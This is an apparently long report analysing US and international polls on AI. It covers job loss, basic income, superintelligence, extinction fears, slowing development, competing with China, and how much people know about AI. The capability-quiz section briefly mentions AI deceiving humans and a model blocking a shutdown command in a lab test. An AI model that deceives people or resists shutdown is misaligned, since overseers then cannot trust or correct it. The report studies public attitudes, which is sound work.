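CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the project's own account, includes some participants' reasons and how many others agreed with them. One participant argued that pay without work would make people lazy and ruin civilisation. 74% of those aged 56 to 65 agreed, compared with only 14% of Buddhists. 62% agreed with an opposing view, that people can do meaningful things without having to work to survive. Both sides want people to have something worthwhile to do, but they disagree about whether people need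 a job for that.

### What people want governments to do

Most Americans want the government to help people who lose work to AI. In a Milken Institute-Harris poll, 80% wanted it to start preparing programmes for workers now (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 74% of voters would back a tax on AI companies if it funded retraining, and the same share if it funded new jobs. Support was 70% if the money went to unemployment insurance and 59% if it went to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

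Working-class voters gave similar answers in a poll for Working Families Power, a campaign group. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 84% supported free retraining for displaced workers. The least popular idea in the poll, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, still had 69% support.

CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI, had Blue Rose show 56,000 Americans short arguments for and against 79 economic policies and then make them choose a side. Respondents saw both arguments because appealing policies are easy to support until someone argues against them. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents. The 12 most popular led by at least 40 points, or 70% to 30%. Policies on training and employment did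 better than those on taxes, income support or new forms of ownership.

People can support a policy without seeing it as a priority. In June 2026, Verasight gave 1,000 Americans a list of options and asked them to tick all the ones they wanted policymakers to adopt (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Only 37.3% ticked free retraining, about half the share that supports it when asked directly. No option won a majority. The most popular, at 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the money out to all Americans. Banning AI altogether drew 17.7%, and 8.7% wanted to do nothing.

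Basic income has divided people for years. In 2017, Pew Research Center found that 60% favoured a guaranteed income if robots and computers could do many human jobs. A few months later, Gallup found 48% in favour of a basic income for workers displaced by AI and 52% against. Among the supporters, 46% (about 22% of all Americans) were willing to pay higher taxes themselves to fund it, while 80% thought companies should pay higher taxes for it. This helps explain why pollsters now attach the idea to a tax on AI companies.

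In a 2016 referendum, over three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income, paid monthly to every adult (Nicholson, *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*). Switzerland was rich and had plenty of work, so the result can't show how people would vote after losing their jobs to AI. But it is a reason not to assume that majority support in a poll would last through a campaign and once voters considered the cost.

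In *No Rage Against the Machines*, political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether people want more government help when they see automation as a threat. In three experiments conducted before ChatGPT existed, she gave American workers information about how automation was affecting jobs and might affect them in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

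It may take a threat to people's own industry. In Jacobs's survey, workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics, and those in Britain were more likely to think the system was rigged. Both tendencies were stronger among people who valued their work for more than the money. These are only correlations, and pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politicians. But if the threat to jobs causes the political pessimism, many displaced workers could stay angry if governments offer them only an income.

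## Whether the public accepts superintelligence and the risk of being replaced

Pollsters studying jobs sometimes ask what people would accept, but those studying superintelligence mostly ask how worried people are or which policies they support. Those questions don't measure whether someone would be willing to see AI take humanity's place, and no published survey seems to have asked a representative sample about that directly. The evidence on whether the public endorses successionism is therefore indirect, and nearly all of it comes from the United States.

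### The closest that surveys have come

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years, including that it "destroys humanity". Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each outcome was, and how good or bad it was overall. On the overall rating, from −100% (bad) to +100% (good), the destruction of humanity averaged −43.4%, about the same as AI causing personal loneliness (−43.5%) and less negative than criminals misusing AI (−66.1%).

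It's hard to believe that Germans think the end of humanity would be about as bad as loneliness. Participants considered it unlikely, and some may not have bothered to condemn something they didn't expect. But they gave a worse rating to AI deciding about people's deaths, which they thought even less likely. The average also doesn't show how opinions were spread. Everyone might have disapproved moderately, or 72% might have given the lowest possible rating and 28% the highest. Germany could therefore have no successionists or millions of them, so the survey can't be used to count them.

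In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters in the United States, 80% preferred a statement that begins "AI should serve people, not replace them", and 10% preferred the alternative. This doesn't show how many voters oppose being replaced, because the statements also differ on other issues. The first also promises human control, privacy, protection for children and accountability for companies. The alternative calls for fast progress and light regulation, and doesn't mention replacing anyone. A voter who cared only about children's safety would have picked the first statement, and a successionist who liked strict privacy laws might have done so too.

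The successionists' argument that AI could be a worthy heir usually depends on AI being conscious, and there is better evidence of public opinion on this part of their case. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American opinion on it since 2021. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings. But 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve to be treated with respect, and 38% supported giving it legal rights. These views are compatible, since someone can oppose building sentient AI and still want it treated well if it is built.

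The Future of Life Institute's poll found even less support for treating AI as a fellow citizen, which Richard Sutton suggested for some systems. In the poll, 70% agreed that AI must not have legal personhood and that companies shouldn't design AI that would deserve it. The poll combined these two claims in one statement, so the 13% who disagreed may have objected to only one. 72% also agreed that AI development must not severely limit humanity's future options or irreversibly reduce its control over its future. A successionist could accept that statement only if humanity were free to change its mind after handing over control.

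### The Future of Life Institute's survey

In October 2025, the same month as its statement calling for a prohibition, the institute published the survey that comes closest to measuring acceptance of superintelligence. The communications firm Bryson Gillette ran it and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The survey asked 2,000 US adults about two kinds of AI, expert-level and superhuman. Expert-level AI, which is roughly AGI, would work on its own and perform as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI is the survey's term for superintelligence.

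For each kind of AI, respondents chose one position on how companies should develop it. Some of the figures come from the Future of Life Institute's own account, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| How companies should develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
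| Positions that Bryson Gillette classes as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI before it is shown to be safe, and almost half of them opposed it even then. Technical safety work at frontier labs doesn't address the objection of those who said "never". The rest of the opponents, 34% of all respondents, would apparently accept superintelligence if it were shown to be safe, although the survey didn't cover who would have to be convinced, or how.

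The institute counts only the 5% as support for the status quo, which is how Max Tegmark arrived at his 95% against a race. But another 11% were content with normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies develop AI now. Counting both groups gives a fairer estimate of 16%, still only about a quarter of the share who want no superhuman AI until it is safe.

The institute campaigns for the policy its survey found popular, so the survey's design needs a closer look than usual. Bryson Gillette says it selected all respondents at random, but it reached them through text messages and a panel. If the panel was opt-in, the stated margin of error of 2.2 points has no firm basis.

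Most respondents had probably never thought about superhuman AI in any detail, so the description they read matters a great deal. It mentioned discoveries beyond the reach of human scientists, and also planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations" in business or war. It said that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, which is fairly even-handed. A more alarming sentence said that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That claim doesn't seem to have persuaded many people, because Bryson Gillette found that few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI.

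Respondents to the survey also rated six possible benefits of superhuman AI as reasons to develop it, and six risks as reasons not to. If the questions came in the same order as the published results, people had just considered both human extinction and the end of scarcity and ageing when they gave their overall position, so it isn't obvious in which direction this influenced their answers.

Sixty-six percent of respondents called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. The institute reports "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons, but all six risks scored between 61% and 66%, so their order means little. About as many respondents accepted the benefits as good reasons to develop it, including 67% for solving major scientific problems. At least 33% must therefore have accepted both scientific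 progress as a reason to build it and extinction as a reason not to.

Twenty-three percent of respondents called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may be successionists. Others probably meant that the risk was too remote to count, and some may have misread the question as asking whether extinction was bad. One follow-up question would have distinguished these groups and provided something close to the missing poll on successionism.

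The survey's policy questions are its weakest part, because respondents could support as many policies as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, but the figures don't show which policy they would have chosen if allowed only one. Regulating AI like software was also more popular than the pause, even though companies can normally sell software without anyone's approval. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet their favourite policy was heavy regulation. Many respondents evidently used "support" to mean that a policy sounded reasonable.

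Most Americans (67%) thought that superhuman AI would be developed, and only 23% thought that either governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. At least 31% must therefore have expected superhuman AI while opposing its development under present conditions, so the 67% figure should not be read as public acceptance.

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, while 30% of respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey two years later said "never". Opposition probably didn't fall that much, because the questions differed. AIMS asked whether people agreed with a ban, whereas Bryson Gillette also offered a conditional option, and many people who would agree to a ban presumably prefer one that ends when the technology is safe. In the institute's 2026 poll, 69% agreed with a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but 24%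 weren't sure. Only 14% were unsure whether powerful AI needs a way for humans to shut it down. People seem to have firmer opinions about keeping control of AI than about superintelligence, a word some of them may rarely have heard.

### Fear of extinction

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about human survival, though some may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Strict control over who can use powerful AI might reassure the first group, but the second would also need evidence that the AI does what its users want.

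How many people seem to fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, half of Quinnipiac's figure. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since AI improved a great deal in the 18 months between the polls and company leaders had just begun to call for a slowdown. But Quinnipiac asked about AI threatening human survival, which is a weaker claim than ending the human race and easier to agree with.

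Estimates of how many people think extinction is *likely* vary just as much. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct. A Yahoo poll from October 2025 apparently found nearly twice as many, judging by the headline of Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also expected it to destroy humanity, at least a tenth must have thought both were likely. Some of them probably hadn't thought about how the two answers fit together, though an AI less intelligent than people could conceivably destroy them, for example by setting off a nuclear war by mistake.

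Jain reports that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, and 25% thought so but didn't rank AI that high. The "don't care" in Jain's headline goes too far, because a voter who can't afford her rent may care about extinction and still put housing and health care first. Surprisingly, though, voters who expect extinction are hardly more likely than voters in general to rank AI as a top issue. Only about 2% of all voters do both, which is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction.

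Someone who really expected AI to kill her children should treat it as a more urgent issue than someone who didn't. Perhaps the people who told Jain's pollster that extinction was likely were thinking of a distant future, since the question, as Jain reports it, gave no date. They may also doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears for his job, told reporters that AI would evolve whatever he did. Or their belief may be too weak to affect what they do. In any of these cases, fear of extinction is poor evidence of how hard people would fight to prevent it.

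The public also has older threats to worry about besides AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could pick up to three most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change. Most people have lived with the threat of nuclear war all their lives without making it their main reason for voting.

### Slowing down or stopping

Americans agree more about the pace of AI development than about how it will turn out. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast.

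The poll came a few weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should slow down, and some respondents may have adopted their view. But that view was already common in May, when 71% gave the same answer in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because the two figures come from different pollsters, the seven-point difference isn't good evidence that people have since relaxed.

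The answer "too fast" is as vague as Pew's question about AI in daily life. Some people who chose it may only want schools to adopt chatbots more slowly, and a company could satisfy them without changing its research.

In September, Quinnipiac asked a more specific question, giving respondents four opinions about what US companies should do and asking which came closest to their own. Of the respondents, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% said companies should slow down. The combined 77% is a larger majority than either of the polls about pace found.

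The 30% support for a pause in Quinnipiac's poll is less than half the 64% who supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Opinion probably didn't soften that much in a year when general attitudes to AI became more negative. The institute's respondents rated the pause on its own, whereas Quinnipiac's had to choose it over slowing down. Quinnipiac's pause was also less demanding, because evaluating a system's safety is much easier than proving that it is safe, yet fewer people chose it. Most likely, many Americans would accept a pause if someone proposed it, but would rather slow AI development down.

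CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. They worried that AI models might act on their own to harm people, but were optimistic about what AI could do for science. This fits the institute's finding that people see good reasons both for and against superhuman AI. People who see both may well want the discoveries to come later and more safely.

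At least one poll question included the trade-off between safety and speed. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and only 9% were opposed. But a delay doesn't sound like much of a sacrifice to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. The question would be a harder test of support if it included an example of what people might lose, such as a cancer drug arriving five years later.

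These polls don't measure how much of a slowdown people want. A lab could slow down by taking an extra six months over each model and still build superintelligence within a few years. The 30% who would stop and the 47% who would slow down together form a large majority against the present pace, but this doesn't show that a majority opposes superintelligence.

### Wanting both restraint and the lead

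CBS News found that Americans wanted the US to develop AI faster than China even though they also wanted development to slow down. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

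The people who think leading in AI is important and those who think AI is moving too fast are to some extent different people. Pew found that 54% of Republicans thought leading was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats, who are more likely to think AI is moving too fast. Only 26% of adults under 30 thought so, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Still, if 77% of Americans think leading is at least somewhat important and 64% think AI is developing too fast, at least 41% must think both, assuming opinion didn't change much between June and October.

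This position is consistent, because one country can keep its lead over another while both slow down. People who hold it would presumably like an agreement under which the United States and China both hold back, which Jacob Coxon also hopes for.

People can also want the lead in some kinds of AI but not others. Pew asked about leading in "artificial intelligence", which includes drug discovery and military drones. A voter might want American companies to be first in both but want nobody to build superintelligence. Others may want the United States to lead so that it can impose restraint. In a 2024 poll reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 50% of voters said the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace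 China.

Most Americans seem to put restraint on AI ahead of competing with China if the two conflict. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told reporters she couldn't see why China's efforts should stop Americans from being more humane about AI. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them extremely important without choosing between them.

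A few pollsters have made people choose. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024) gave adults in Britain a similar choice.

| Poll | More cautious option | More competitive option |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, US, 2024 | Use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI: 50% | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
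| Fox News, US, 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Center for Data Innovation, UK, 2024 | Prioritise responsible development: 43% | Prioritise staying at the frontier: 39% |

Fox's result deserves the most weight of the three. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, drew the sample at random from a national voter file, and included a reason for each side in the question. The AI Policy Institute, which paid for the 2024 American poll, advocates a more cautious path for AI. The institute also found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI, but it described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists could use, a goal few people would oppose.

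The Center for Data Innovation, which sponsored the British poll, is a technology think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, so its sympathies lie in the other direction. The poll's nearly even result could reflect its wording or a real difference between the countries. British people may, for example, worry more about falling behind the United States and China. Either way, the American majority for caution may not exist everywhere.

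Support for racing also looks stronger when a question doesn't mention the possible downsides. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters a statement by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, without naming him. It said the country must do everything it can to help its companies win, including cutting a lot of red tape. 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of such views. That may be true overall, but clearly more voters agreed with this statement than disagreed. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal attempts to block state AI laws.

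None of these questions includes the hardest case, in which China refuses to slow down and will build superintelligence first if the United States holds back. Respondents who choose the careful approach may be assuming that America will win anyway. Pew's poll suggests that this can't explain most of the support for caution, because only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI. Three times as many thought China was ahead, and a third weren't sure. Supporters of caution might still change their minds if a president told them that a Chinese superintelligence was a year away.

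### How bad people think extinction would be

Answers about extinction also depend on what people think would be lost. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two than between the last two. He thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because survivors of the second could rebuild civilisation, and humanity might then have a very long future.

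In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people find human extinction uniquely bad. They surveyed 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. Most thought humanity should try to prevent its own extinction. The researchers then described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, said whether the first and second or the second and third differed more. Participants counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%.

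Only about 23% of people saw human extinction as a different kind of catastrophe. Most saw it only as a terrible one, which suggests that they were mainly thinking about the people who would die. By that measure, going from no deaths to the death of 80% of humanity is four times as bad as going from 80% to extinction, since it kills four times as many people.

Schubert and colleagues changed the scenario to test this explanation. When the victims were zebras, about 45% of participants judged extinction uniquely bad. When the catastrophe killed nobody but left either 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, about 47% did. The share also rose when the researchers told participants to consider the long-term consequences, and that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe but never return after the larger one. When they added that survivors would build a future much better than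 the present, most participants judged extinction uniquely bad.

People don't need to study philosophy to care about the long-term future, but they often don't think of it unless someone brings it up. Quinnipiac's question about human survival doesn't mention it, so some of the 73% who are concerned may have been thinking of their own and their family's deaths without considering the generations that would never exist. If pollsters raised the subject, people might object more strongly to even a small risk of extinction. But they might also give more weight to what AI could do for future generations, so support for a permanent ban wouldn't necessarily rise.

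The infertility scenario is the closest to a gradual, peaceful succession. Removing the deaths made people more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad, which counts against the idea that they would accept replacement as long as nobody got hurt, but more than half still didn't consider it uniquely bad. A successionist could also point out that people cared about how good the future would be, and argue that an AI civilisation might be better than a human one.

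The experiments can't settle that, because everyone in the good future was human and nothing replaced humanity in any scenario. Researchers could easily add a successor by repeating the infertility scenario and telling a random half of participants that conscious, happy AI would carry on civilisation after the last person died. If both halves gave the same answers, it would mean that people mind the loss of humanity itself and that a worthy successor wouldn't make up for it.

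## How much the public knows about AI progress, and whether knowledge changes opinion

Participants in Schubert's experiments judged human extinction differently once the researchers drew their attention to future generations. Americans' wish to slow AI down might also change if they knew more about AI. That knowledge could be that AI exists, how it works, what it can do now, or what the frontier labs plan to build, and a person can know one of these things without knowing the others. A translator who uses a chatbot every day may know how well it translates a Spanish contract but not know that the company behind it wants to build superintelligence.

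### Hearing about AI and knowing how it works

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of US adults had heard at least a little about AI by February 2026, and 48% had heard or read a lot, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked people what technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

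Few people claim to know much about AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll described by DC Journal, 98% of respondents had seen or heard something about it in the previous year, but only 8% considered themselves very knowledgeable.

Most people do know what a chatbot is for. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed a survey of 2,301 US adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research ran in August 2025. In that survey, 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew what happens when a chatbot replies:

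| What people think a chatbot does when it answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned (correct) | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Has a human in the background write the answer | 6% |

Someone who picked one of the four answers at random would be right 25% of the time, so the 28% may include many lucky guesses.

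Offering money for correct answers doesn't seem to help much. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues paid people in the United States, Germany and Italy for correct answers about large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, for their paper *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Respondents could say that these models make predictions, follow predefined rules, or have a form of intelligence that replicates how the brain works. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the third expected from random guessing. This suggests that many people have a wrong idea of how LLMs work, rather than no idea. The answer about the brain has some basis, though, because LLMs run on artificial neural networks, which were partly inspired by real ones.

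Most Americans know they can't rely on everything a chatbot tells them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. Only 47% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up, so a pollster who tested only the term would have underestimated how many people know about the problem. Mishra's worry that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much still seems plausible.

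For the same reason, it doesn't matter much that only 34% of Americans knew what LLM stands for in an April 2026 YouGov poll. Someone can know that it stands for "large language model" and still think the model looks up its answers in a database. 60% of Generation Z answered correctly, compared with 18% of baby boomers, but that may only show who has come across the abbreviation.

Using AI doesn't teach people much about how it works. Among regular chatbot users in Mishra's analysis, 27% chose the correct description and 44% chose the database description, almost the same as everyone else. Non-users were slightly more likely to know what a hallucination is. In the YouGov survey, 41% of daily users knew what LLM stands for, only 7 points more than the general public.

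### What AI can do, and what the labs plan

Knowing how fast AI is improving is more relevant to research direction than knowing how a chatbot works. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AI's future. In April and May 2026, it asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

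During the survey, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. If the length then doubled every 3.6 months, the pace reported for recent models, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026. This estimate is rough because the pace may differ at that success rate. If it is about right, the public's forecast was off by more than a decade and the experts' by more than three years.

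The public sometimes expects fast progress. In 2023, the median American in the AIMS survey expected AGI in only two years, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). In 2025, 49% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey expected expert-level AI within two years. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, though the panel's strict definition requires AI to outperform top professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The public therefore expects AGI much sooner than experts do, but expects AI to master a day-long programming task much later than they do. Different people answered these surveys, but the most likely explanation for the mismatch is that "AGI" doesn't mean anything very specific to most respondents.

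There is much less evidence on whether people know what the labs intend. Most Americans told CBS News that AI companies are trying to replace workers, which suggests general suspicion more than familiarity with any company's plans. Before asking for opinions on superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute told its survey respondents that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build it, so the answers don't show how many already knew. Public awareness of these plans matters for consent, because people can hardly object to a project they have never heard of.

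### The capability quiz

Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, also tested what people knew about AI's abilities in autumn 2025. Respondents saw 16 abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. The firm gave 24% a high score (at least 12 correct answers), 61% a moderate score (8 to 11) and 15% a low score (7 or fewer).

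Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it couldn't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half said that AI could already deceive humans, and fewer said that it could already act to prevent people from shutting it down. The firm counted both answers as correct.

High scorers were much more worried about superhuman AI than low scorers. The table shows how many people in each group accepted certain risks as good reasons not to develop it, and certain benefits as good reasons to develop it.

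| Reason | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: possible human extinction | 79% | 48% |
| Risk: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 52% |
| Risk: AI replacing human decision-making | 75% | 49% |
| Benefit: abundance and an end to scarcity | 71% | 54% |
| Benefit: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 59% |
| Benefit: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 55% |

Averaged over the six risks in the survey, high scorers were about 25 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see a good reason against superhuman AI. Averaged over the six benefits, they were only about 8 points more likely to see a good reason for it. Low scorers may have accepted fewer reasons of both kinds because they paid less attention and so chose "not sure" or a neutral answer more often, but that doesn't explain why the difference is so much larger for risks.

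People who say they know a lot about AI have quite different opinions from people who scored well. Unrestricted development had the support of 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers. Self-described experts were also more than twice as likely as high scorers to think that governments or technical obstacles would prevent superhuman AI (36% against 15%). Some of them may know one kind of AI well and little about the rest, while others probably overrate their knowledge.

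Frequent users are similarly enthusiastic in other polls. In May 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 Americans for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Americans overall trusted their member of Congress more than an AI company's chief executive on how to regulate AI, by 34% to 26%, but the 18% who use AI several times a day preferred the chief executive, by 44% to 34%. On nearly every question, these frequent users' answers differed from the national results by 20 to 40 points. (Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the sponsors of the gala where the network presented these findings.) Regular users know hardly more than others about how chatbots work, so a better understanding of the technology probably isn't why they like it. They may like AI because it's useful to them, or use it because they already liked it.

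The quiz results can't show that people would become more cautious if they learned more about AI. High scorers are older and better educated than low scorers, and either difference could affect their opinions. Worry may also lead people to learn more, since someone frightened by a news story about AI may go on to read about it. Comparing people of the same age and education wouldn't rule out that explanation.

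Another difficulty is that the answer key gives points for believing that AI already deceives people and resists being switched off. Suppose Martha and Joe each get 11 of the other 14 questions right. Martha believes both claims, so she scores 13 and Bryson Gillette puts her in the high group, while Joe believes neither, scores 11 and is placed in the moderate group. If Martha is also more worried about losing control of AI, this will look like an effect of knowledge, though the only difference between them is that she already thought AI was harder to control. The firm could check how much this matters by rescoring everyone without those two questions.

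Some of the answers are also debatable. A model that blocks a shutdown command in a laboratory test has arguably acted to prevent its own shutdown, but Joe might reasonably have thought the question was about products people can buy. The firm also marks people on whether AI can feel genuine emotions, which nobody can verify. Other answers will go out of date. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would be able to run a successful company within three years may prove better informed than someone who said never.

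There is little evidence from other countries, and it relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that Swedes who rated their knowledge highly tended to predict a later date for uncontrollable superintelligence, but the relationship was weak. The American results give reason to doubt such self-ratings.

### What happens when researchers inform people

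A randomised experiment is a better way to find out whether learning about AI changes people's opinions. Researchers divide people into groups by chance, give each group different information, and compare their opinions afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, education and prior worry, so a large difference in their answers is probably due to the information.

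In March 2024, political scientists Baobao Zhang and Anil Menon tested whether forecasts of AI progress change people's opinions. They divided 2,440 American participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no forecast. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read an earlier date were generally no more worried about losing jobs and no more supportive of a basic income, retraining or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different.

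The only date that significantly raised worry about job loss by itself was 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the researchers suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. If so, many participants read that AI would soon transform work but didn't believe it. The same warning might have more effect now that more people have seen what AI can do.

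The study was also too small to rule out modest changes in opinion. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups could be as large as 5.6 percentage points. If a forecast had raised support for retraining by three points, the study would probably not have detected it.

Battiston and colleagues had 11,418 participants, enough to detect smaller effects. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0. The optimistic statement, which said AI would raise productivity and create jobs, lowered it by 2.6 points, to about 61%.

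These statements mixed information with persuasion. Battiston and colleagues wrote them as speeches by an imaginary politician, and each ended with a promise of new policies. The results therefore show how far a speech can move opinion in a few minutes, not quite what people would think if they understood AI better. The speeches didn't make people more active, and those who read the optimistic or balanced one were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did.

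General forecasts may matter less to people than seeing what AI can do in their own job. In an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), cited by Battiston and colleagues, workers watched videos of LLMs performing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos changed their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Zhang's earlier experiments gave workers general information about automation, which did not change their views on welfare.

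All of these experiments were about jobs and economic policy. None seems to have measured whether people become more or less willing to accept superintelligence when they learn how fast AI is improving or what the labs are planning. The experiments cast doubt both on the idea that the public would demand radical policies if it knew the truth and on the idea that a little reassurance would make its concerns disappear.

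### Why experts are more optimistic

In some ways, AI experts are much less concerned than the public, as we would expect if ignorance explained the public's concerns. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. Both groups answered in 2024, so the figures are no longer current, but the comparison is still useful.

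| Opinion in 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

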